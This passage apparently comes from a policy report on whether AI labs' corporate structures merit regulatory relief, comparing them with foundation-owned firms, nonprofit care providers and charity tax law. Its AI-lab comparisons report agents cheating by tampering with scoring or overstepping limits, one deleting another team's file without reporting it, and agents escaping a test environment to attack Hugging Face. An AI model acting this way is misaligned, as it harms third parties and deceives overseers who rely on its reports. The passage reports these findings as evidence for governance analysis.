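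A vacancy can upset this balance. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board shortly before the listing. The trust had four seats, one of them empty, and other shareholders had three. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The balance will also change as the founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once Class F disappears. Replacing most of an elected board will then take at least two annual votes, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on.

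### How others can override the trust

Anthropic's stockholders have been able to bypass the trust from the beginning. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who advised on the trust's design, explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This was a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement with the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

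In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions as well as fill board seats, but that the trust's terms remained undisclosed. Anthropic published the agreement four days later. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits to the S-1.

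Mowshowitz concludes that under the new arrangement, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class E shares give employees this role. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares, before the filing, as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses them. The founders therefore need employees' support to remove the trust's check, but those employees work for them, and many likely own shares that could lose value if a product is delayed.

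Investors can also influence a company without voting. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares, but both companies also sell Anthropic computing power. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But regardless of who elected the directors, a long delay to a model could make it harder for Anthropic to meet its commitments.

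### Controlled-company status

Stock exchanges already exempt some companies from governance rules because of who controls them. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, an independent pay committee, and independent directors in charge of board nominations. It lifts all three requirements for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. The company must disclose that it relies on the exemption, and it still needs an independent audit committee.

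Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the nominating committee. The trust needs that committee's consent for the seventh director, so the exemption helps the founders limit the trust's power.

Controlled-company status is a precedent for relief based on structure, and an exchange can check it by counting votes. But its rationale differs from that of the AI proposal. Nasdaq accepts that an owner with a majority of the votes is entitled to choose the directors. It does not assume that controlled companies behave better, and both Meta and Anthropic qualify.

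### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and offer employees equity, but capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own successors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on who sat on the board.

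On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal authority to do so, and no investor could overrule them. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many employees had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Within five days OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

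The crisis was an imperfect test of a safety structure, because the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that worries about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. The firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Still, the board's power to dismiss a chief executive proved hard to use once the staff and the main supplier of computing power sided with him. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees could also threaten to leave, and Class E shares would give them a formal vote on some matters.

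In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A nonprofit holds its assets for a charitable purpose, which state attorneys general can go to court to protect. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could therefore contest the plan. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

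OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new PBC, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding. In return, the two obtained several commitments:

- The foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
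- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see its information.
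- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second commitment is stricter than ordinary PBC law because it sets a single priority instead of requiring a balance of interests. OpenAI's board gave the committee the power to delay a release in September 2024 and could have revoked it, but the 2025 agreements made that power a commitment to state officials. Those officials can enforce the agreements, while no public authority has a comparable role in enforcing Anthropic's trust.

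The foundation is less independent of the company than the ownership chart suggests. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, including Altman. The same people could therefore approve a release as company directors and then be asked to stop it as foundation directors. Delaware gave OpenAI one year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, counting Kolter, did not also sit on the PBC's board.

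The agreements can also change. OpenAI was still a PBC in November 2026, as Ortutay notes, but an expert told Fortune in June that it might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. The two offices would then have to decide how much of the arrangement to give up. They would have more leverage than a regulator who could only read OpenAI's charter, because their 2025 bargain, like McDonnell and Rozenshtein's proposal, gave the company something it wanted in exchange for control over its structure.

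### xAI, Google and Meta

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to a PBC. Nevada's records show that the company ended that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Later court papers from xAI's side still described it as a benefit corporation, and the change drew no public attention until August 2025. If a regulator had applied lighter rules to xAI based on its founding documents and never rechecked its status, those rules could have stayed in place for more than a year after the status ended.

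xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX has two classes of voting shares, which give Musk significant voting power, according to the investing platform Webull. This protects Musk from other shareholders but creates no separate body to check his decisions on safety.

Google's founders have similar protection. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, its Class A shares one, and its Class C shares none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B shares and together hold just over half the votes. Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay points out that the motto was not legally binding. The leaders of DeepMind, the AI lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

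Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, and can decide shareholder elections alone. He could delay a model for safety reasons without fearing that investors would vote him out, but he could also replace directors who asked for a delay. Anthropic's founders have much the same security in the general vote, but that vote decides only three board seats outright.

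Meta's directors also cannot put the public's interests ahead of shareholders', as a PBC's directors can. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should have considered how Meta's conduct harmed the rest of the economy, and so shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors must serve shareholders as owners of that particular company. Under that rule, directors can spend money on safety if they believe it will protect the company's long-term value, but not if they expect only outsiders to benefit.

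## Whether corporate structure makes a company safer

If AI companies with safety-oriented structures are safer than the rest, the structure may have changed their decisions or merely attracted careful founders. A regulator that wants to move inspectors away from low-risk companies doesn't need to know which explanation is right, as long as the relief is too small to attract careless companies. The subsidy argument requires the structure to change decisions, because a company that adopts it to get relief and then behaves as before has given the public nothing in return. The extreme proposal to let only companies with a preferred structure develop AI also requires this, because regulators can't use a structure that every developer has to identify the careful ones. Liability relief requires it too, because the structure has to make up for the lost deterrence.

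### Foundation-owned companies

Too few AI labs exist to settle the question, so McDonnell and Rozenshtein look to companies owned by nonprofit foundations, which are rare in the United States but common in Denmark. Such a foundation, known as an industrial foundation, has no owners who can demand dividends, its charter usually commits it to keeping the company, and its board typically chooses its own successors. The OpenAI Foundation resembles this model more than Anthropic's trust does, because the trust has no claim on profits. McDonnell and Rozenshtein call the evidence on how foundation-owned companies perform "mixed but fairly positive".

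The most detailed Danish evidence concerns stability. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with roughly 50,000 other companies a year from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms borrowed less, with shareholders' equity averaging 52 percent of their assets, against 42 percent at the other companies. After adjustments for size, industry and profits, the gap was 11 percentage points against all other firms and 6 against family-owned firms. A smaller share of the foundation-owned firms closed or merged into another company, though the difference from family-owned firms was not significant.

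Thomsen and colleagues also estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned firms survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10 percent of others. They acknowledge that part of the difference arises because foundations usually get their companies when founders donate existing ones. A business that fails in its fifth year, before it could be donated, is counted among the other firms. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), a correction published the next year, disclosed that nine industrial foundations had helped to fund the research.

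Low debt and long life are also poor measures of public safety, since a frontier developer could have both and still release a dangerous model. On a broader index of long-term behaviour, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers investment, employment and financing, foundation-owned firms averaged 0.48 and others 0.46. The foundations also cared about profit. After a loss-making year, departures of top managers rose more at foundation-owned firms than at others, although the difference was not significant among large firms.

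Ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance come closer to measuring how a company treats outsiders. Researchers matched listed foundation-owned firms from 28 countries with similar companies over the years 2003 to 2020. One version of the study, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability International Evidence*, reported that the foundation-owned firms had higher ESG scores than family firms and did no worse than investor-owned firms. Another version, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, reported that they scored higher than companies of similar size and industry. *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, a co-author's article for IE University, put the advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The result seems to depend on which companies are used for comparison.

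Taking power away from investors doesn't always raise these scores. Gega, Höhler and colleagues (2025) studied 936 European food and farming companies and found that investor-owned firms had better ESG performance than family firms and cooperatives, but also took more risks. Thomsen himself urges caution in an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, because studies of foundation ownership often rely on very few observations. He roughly estimates that the world has 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies.

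### Nursing homes and dialysis centres

Health care has far more data, including data on deaths. Nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes offer the same service under the same regulator, and a for-profit home can raise its profits by hiring fewer nurses. Residents are often too frail to complain or move out. The worry about AI labs is similar, because a company can save money by cutting back on safety work that its customers can't see.

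The largest meta-analysis described in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) covered 82 studies. Nonprofit homes had 11 percent more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes and 9 percent fewer pressure ulcers. They also seemed to have fewer regulatory violations and to restrain residents less often, but chance could explain both differences. All statistically significant measures favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three.

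Sicker people may end up in one kind of home, which would distort these comparisons. Two American studies that Ronald and colleagues discuss addressed this by using how far people lived from each kind of home. People tend to enter a home nearby, so whether the nearest one is nonprofit affects where they go, but presumably not how ill they are. Across almost 14,000 homes, both studies found that for-profit homes sent more residents to hospital, and one also found that their residents had worse mobility, pain and daily functioning.

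That method shows that nonprofit homes give better care to similar residents, but not that nonprofit status is the cause, because people who care more about residents may be more likely to found or work for nonprofits. Regulators could use a similar result about AI companies to decide where to send inspectors, but it wouldn't justify paying companies to change their corporate structure.

Homes that change ownership provide a better test. Ronald and colleagues report that homes in the United States and Sweden got worse on some measures after becoming for-profit, which is consistent with the change in ownership causing the decline. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved both before and after the change. Nonprofit status can't have caused the earlier improvement, so whatever led these homes to convert may also have made them better. An editorial published alongside the meta-analysis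 called the observational evidence too weak to guide policy. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, arguing that regulators should protect vulnerable residents without waiting for a randomized trial that will never take place.

Newer data also show a higher risk of death in for-profit care homes, though not everywhere. Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, followed 205,079 Australians during their first year in a home and matched residents with similar health. The risk of death was 13 percent higher in for-profit than in nonprofit homes in cities and 17 percent higher in inner regional areas, but about the same in remote areas. In inner regional areas, the risk was also 20 percent higher in government homes than in nonprofit homes, so the profit motive can't fully explain the differences.

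Some older American studies found lower mortality in for-profit care homes. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* identifies weaknesses in several of them. One followed residents for only six months. Another counted only deaths inside the home, which makes for-profit homes look safer than they are if they are quicker to send dying residents to hospital.

Even if nonprofit nursing homes are better on average, a regulator may learn little about a particular home from its profit status. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* covered 10,168 homes and found lower quality in for-profit homes in 23 of 30 comparisons at similar prices. But profit status and price together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in quality. If inspectors visited nonprofit homes less often on this basis, they would neglect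 many bad ones.

Research on dialysis centres has found a similar pattern and prompted a similar dispute. *Mortality at For-Profit Versus Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* (2020) pooled nine observational studies covering 1.16 million patient-years. The odds of death were 7 percent higher at for-profit centres, which would mean about 3,800 avoidable deaths a year in the United States if the difference were causal. Centres that had changed their profit status would have provided the best evidence about cause, but the review excluded them.

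Another American study, *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, found that patients at nonprofit centres had 4 percent fewer hospital admissions after standard adjustments for age, race, sex and time on dialysis. The difference disappeared once the researchers also accounted for region, how long the centre had been under the same owner, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. Patients at nonprofit centres seem to have had better care before they arrived. This result concerns admissions, so it does not overturn the pooled finding on deaths.

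A company's competitors also affect how it behaves. Ronald and colleagues note that where for-profit nursing homes dominate, some nonprofits start to put revenue ahead of quality, as their competitors do. For-profit homes also tend to be better where nonprofit or public homes dominate. Frontier AI looks more like the first kind of market, so competition may make a safety-oriented lab behave somewhat more like its rivals.

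All this evidence comes from comparing full nonprofits with businesses, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations with investors who expect a return. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that benefit corporations do little to restrain the profit motive, but they base this on the legal design of these companies, not on measurements of how they behave. Their behavior is hard to measure, partly because many benefit corporations fail to publish the reports the law requires.

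### Comparing the AI labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of the labs' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six domains. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places.

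The comparison is partly circular because company structure is one of the 37 indicators. It belongs to the governance domain, so one way to check its influence is to average the grades for the other five domains.

| Company | Structure | Overall score | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefit corporation; trust and founders share control of the board | 2.66 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | Benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | 2.28 | 2.12 |
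| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| xAI | For-profit company; benefit corporation until 2024 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The order stays the same, though OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears. Scores vary more among the companies without a safety structure than between those companies and the leaders. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 overall, while DeepSeek, which the Future of Life Institute also lists as a for-profit company, scored 0.47. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in about half a year without changing its structure.

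If structure had no connection with safety, two given companies would still take the top two of nine places one time in 36. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that structure is the cause. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and both companies began with people who were unusually worried about AI, so they are closer to one observation than two. The index also rewards companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a company's views could affect whether it does either. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

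Testing the models themselves avoids that problem. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could tamper with the scoring, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or overstep a limit. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

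| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ widely between models from the same company, so something other than corporate structure must have a large effect on them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Claude Fable 5.2. These differences make it harder to credit corporate structure for the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

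The margins of error are wide too. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1 percent. The top of that range is close to Gemini 4 Neon's rate. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it grades. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

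The UK government's AI Security Institute got a different ranking earlier in the year, when it ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. OpenAI's newer models then did better than Anthropic's on Gray Swan's test, with no comparable change in either company's structure. The tasks and models differed, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. CyberScoop reported that the institute's researchers think cheating stems from the techniques companies use to train and align a model, and that they found no link with how capable the model is. A board could influence those techniques, but only through many technical decisions that it never sees.

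With so few companies, most of which chose their own structures, neither the grades nor the cheating rates can yield a causal estimate.

### Safety promises under pressure

A lab's conduct when safety is expensive is better evidence than its grades. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Of the four, only Anthropic and OpenAI have safety-oriented corporate structures.

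Anthropic's change drew particular criticism. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company not to go ahead with more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in 2026, loosened that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The index's reviewers called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

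Anthropic's reasoning is close to McDonnell and Rozenshtein's point that caution at one lab protects nobody from a catastrophe at another. Trustees devoted entirely to humanity's long-term benefit might have accepted that reasoning, so the change is weak evidence that commercial pressure overcame the trust. It does show that a safety-oriented structure does not prevent a company from changing its commitments. A regulator that relaxed its rules because of the structure would be relying on the company's leaders to decide how much restraint is wise at the time, based partly on what they think competitors are doing.

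The labs have since moved toward conditional promises. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that each offer requires several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop together on terms they can all verify. None of the companies has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary corporation, again took much the same position as the two labs with special structures.

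Anthropic has kept to some expensive limits. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. It also withheld Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance, from general release, and released a successor with more safeguards to the public in June 2026. The index's reviewers still criticized Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's limits because a human made the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, then gradually reversed those bans.

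OpenAI paused some of its work after two incidents. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, about 1,200 of its agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its November article *Managing frontier AI risk*. It resumed with no live internet access during frontier training and with a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

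Eleven days without training sets a company back in a close race. But an ordinary corporation would also have reasons to stop after losing control of a model, such as lawsuits and the risk of government intervention. The pause would support the case for OpenAI's structure if the foundation's safety committee had imposed it on reluctant managers. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before broad use rather than afterwards, and that it end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers.

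The same question applies to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its handling of Mythos. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and might have made both decisions even without a trust. The clearest evidence of the structure's effect would be a decision in which directors chosen for safety overruled managers who wanted to go ahead. The best-known clash between directors and managers at either lab is still the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, and worries about product safety did not prompt it.

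## Tax relief for charities

US tax law already grants relief on the basis of legal form and purpose, so charities are the closest precedent for the AI proposal. An organization that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. *Tax Administration* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the rationale to 1938: the government loses revenue, but charities provide benefits that public money might otherwise have to pay for. In the subsidy argument for AI labs, relief is likewise given in return for something the public wants.

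### What a charity must be and do

An applicant for tax exemption must pass an organizational test of its founding document. According to *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the founding document must limit the organization to exempt purposes, such as charity, education or science. It must not empower the organization to do anything else, except as an insubstantial part of its activities.

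To pass the operational test, an organization must engage primarily in activities that accomplish its exempt purposes. Failing either test rules out the exemption, so organizations need evidence of both structure and practice.

A charity must also serve public rather than private interests. It can pay reasonable salaries, but it can't distribute its profits to founders, directors or other insiders, or exist mainly to enrich outsiders. In *Form 1023-EZ Now Elicits Additional Information*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), gives the example of farmers' markets. The IRS revoked the charitable status of at least two in 2017 because they primarily served the vendors, who gained a profitable outlet for their goods.

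If a charity closes, its assets must go to another exempt purpose or to a government for a public purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an organization fails the organizational test if its articles or state law would give the assets to members or shareholders. A clause in the articles can satisfy this requirement, and in some cases state law can too, according to an IRS legal memo, *PMTA 2024-02* (2024). The rule, often called an asset lock, stops founders from building up an organization with tax-free income and then closing it to take the money.

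### How the government polices charities

Most charities must file a yearly return, Form 990, which covers their income, spending, governance and pay. The smallest file only a brief electronic notice, and churches don't have to file. The returns are public, and GAO notes that they can be people's only source of information about what a charity does. Charity law thus lowers taxes but adds a disclosure duty that most private companies don't have.

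The IRS can use excise taxes to punish misconduct without closing the charity. An insider who receives excessive pay owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if they fail to correct it in time. State attorneys general can also go to court to protect charitable assets, and this power gave two of them leverage over OpenAI's restructuring.

The heaviest sanction is loss of exempt status, after which donors can no longer deduct their gifts. A charity loses its status automatically if it fails to file its required annual form for three years in a row. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) reports 56,932 automatic revocations in the 2025 fiscal year, across all kinds of exempt organizations, and only 44 that followed an examination. Nearly all revocations were therefore for missing forms, which a computer can detect.

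The IRS rarely examines exempt organizations' returns. In fiscal 2025 it examined 889 returns in the main Form 990 series, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million information returns that year, so the rate was roughly one in 1,700. MinistryWatch's *Data Book Brief* lists 1,343 examinations in 2022, 1,020 in 2023 and 666 in 2024, which makes the 2025 figure a partial recovery. The increase may not last, because the IRS division that oversees exempt organizations has since lost about 32 percent of its staff to resignation programmes.

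Relief based on legal form doesn't have to lead to low audit rates. The IRS oversees about 1.9 million exempt organizations, whereas an AI regulator would oversee a handful of frontier developers. The IRS audits a far larger share when it deals with a small number of very large companies. By the end of fiscal 2025, it had examined or was examining 35.9 percent of the 2021 tax returns from corporations with at least $20 billion in assets.

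A government can also misuse its power to revoke relief. *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), an article from the law firm Fox Rothschild, says the administration's public statements suggest a focus on left-leaning organizations and those formed by political adversaries. The audit totals don't show whether politics affected which charities the IRS examined. But an AI developer that depended on relief would have reason to fear losing it after a dispute with the government, even one unrelated to safety.

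### Approvals through the short application form

In 2014 the IRS introduced Form 1023-EZ, a short application of mostly checkboxes. It is for organizations with annual receipts of no more than $50,000 and assets under $250,000. Applicants attest, under penalty of perjury, that they meet the organizational test, but they don't have to send in their founding documents.

In a 2015 study, the Taxpayer Advocate Service read the articles of incorporation of a representative sample of 408 organizations that the IRS had approved this way. The sample came from 20 states that publish these documents online for free. ThinkAdvisor's *Oops IRS Wrongly Gave Tax Exempt Status to Many EZ Filers* (2016) reports that 37 percent failed the organizational test. The articles of 30 percent had no acceptable purpose clause, 23 percent had no adequate clause on what would happen to their assets, and some failed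 on both counts.

Later studies found failure rates from 26 percent to 46 percent. In 2017 the office sampled 337 organizations and 42 percent failed, according to the law firm Wagenmaker Law. The IRS then began asking applicants to describe their mission or main activities in up to 255 characters, but the failure rate didn't fall. Stokeld (2020), in *Many Groups Granted Tax-Exempt Status Don't Qualify*, reported that it was 46 percent in the 2019 study. All the samples covered only corporations in states with free online records, so the national rate could differ.

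The IRS also found many unqualified applicants when it checked. It approved 95 percent of short forms overall, but only 77 percent when its staff reviewed documents or asked for basic information, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Recognition as a Tax-Exempt Organization*. Some errors were visible on the form. Among approvals from April to June 2018, the Taxpayer Advocate Service found 21 organizations with "LLC" in their names and at least 18 apparent churches, although neither may use the short form.

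The studies measure how often the IRS approved organizations that failed a legal condition, not how many of them misused their status. A group whose charter lacks a required clause may still do good work, and a fraudster can copy the required clauses from the sample that the IRS publishes. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Additional Skepticism of Form 1023-EZ* does refer to 56 fraudulent organizations that won approval with the short form.

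The Taxpayer Advocate Service asked the IRS to collect founding documents from applicants whose states don't publish them for free. The IRS refused. In its reply, which appears in the Service's *Exempt Organizations*, it said that these documents don't show how an organization will operate, which helps determine whether it qualifies. It added that reviewing them would burden small organizations and slow approvals.

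The Taxpayer Advocate Service answered that a charter sometimes describes an organization's plans exactly. One approved applicant's articles listed establishing and operating a farmers' market as its only purpose, which should have led the IRS to ask more questions. The IRS approved another applicant that no longer legally existed because its state had dissolved it. The law also makes the organizational test a condition of the exemption, regardless of how much the documents show about later conduct.

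If the IRS is right that founding documents are a poor guide to how an organization will behave, they are also a weak reason to trust it, which undermines the case for basing regulatory relief on corporate structure. But a regulator that grants relief because of a founding document should still read it. Under the short form, the IRS took applicants' word about both their structure and their activities.

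The Taxpayer Advocate Service found these defects simply by reading the charters, so the errors don't show that charters are hard to check. The IRS closed 145,202 applications for exempt status in fiscal 2025, according to its *Service to taxpayers*, so it has a strong incentive to save time on each one. An AI regulator would have time to read every developer's charter in full, although the trusts and share classes at a company like Anthropic would take much longer to understand than a small charity's purpose clause.

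### Whether nonprofit hospitals earn their exemption

The IRS has more trouble judging what a hospital does than how it is organized. Until 1969 it required tax-exempt hospitals to treat patients who couldn't pay, as far as their finances allowed. It then replaced that rule with a community benefit standard, which lists six factors that can show a hospital serves the public. They include an emergency room open to all, a policy of accepting any patient who can pay, and the use of surplus funds for better care, training or research. Another factor, a board of independent civic leaders from the community, concerns corporate structure.

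No single factor is required, and several no longer distinguish charitable hospitals from for-profit ones. A 1986 law requires every hospital with an emergency room to provide emergency treatment whether or not the patient can pay, and for-profit hospitals also accept patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes. GAO concluded that a hospital could, in theory, keep its tax exemption while spending little or nothing on free or discounted care.

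GAO found 30 hospitals that reported no spending on community benefits in 2016. IRS officials said this would indicate potential noncompliance, but they could not tell GAO whether they had referred any hospital for audit on these grounds in the previous five years. They also said the IRS had not revoked any hospital's tax exemption in the previous ten years for providing too little community benefit.

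The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added more specific duties. An exempt hospital must assess its community's health needs every three years, publish a financial assistance policy, limit what it charges patients who qualify for help, and check whether patients qualify before taking steps such as suing them. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2023), a statement to Congress, called the legal requirements easy for the IRS to confirm and community benefits harder to verify. The accounting firm EY (2025) described a hospital that lost its exemption for procedural faults. The hospital had not adopted a plan to act on its needs assessment, and the assessment did not clearly state which hospital it covered.

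The same law requires the IRS to review every exempt hospital's community benefits at least once every three years. IRS staff do this from tax returns and public sources without contacting the hospital. In 2022 the agency narrowed the review, cutting its questionnaire from 207 questions to 17, and referrals for full examination fell by 98 percent within two years. The fall seems to reflect a weaker review more than a sudden improvement in hospitals' conduct, although TIGTA wrote in its 2026 report that hospitals have become more familiar with the rules and that compliance is improving. TIGTA also identified 142 hospitals that the IRS should have been reviewing but had missed.

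Researchers and hospitals disagree about whether the public gets enough in return for the tax relief, mainly because they count different things. The first two rows of this table are academic estimates reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026). The third comes from an EY study that the American Hospital Association cites, as reported in Chief Healthcare Executive's *More than 1,900 hospitals give less in benefits than they get*.

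| Estimate | Year | Value of tax relief | Value of what hospitals provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, charity care only | 2021 | $37.4 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Academic, all community benefits counted | 2021 | $37.4 billion | $94 billion |
| EY, community benefits | 2019 | $12.4 billion | $110.9 billion |

Hospitals gave back less than half the value of their tax relief according to the first estimate and about nine times its value according to the last. Part of the gap arises because the academic figure includes $20.4 billion in state and local relief, while an earlier EY estimate, which GAO cites, covered only federal revenue. The rest comes from differences in what was counted as a benefit.

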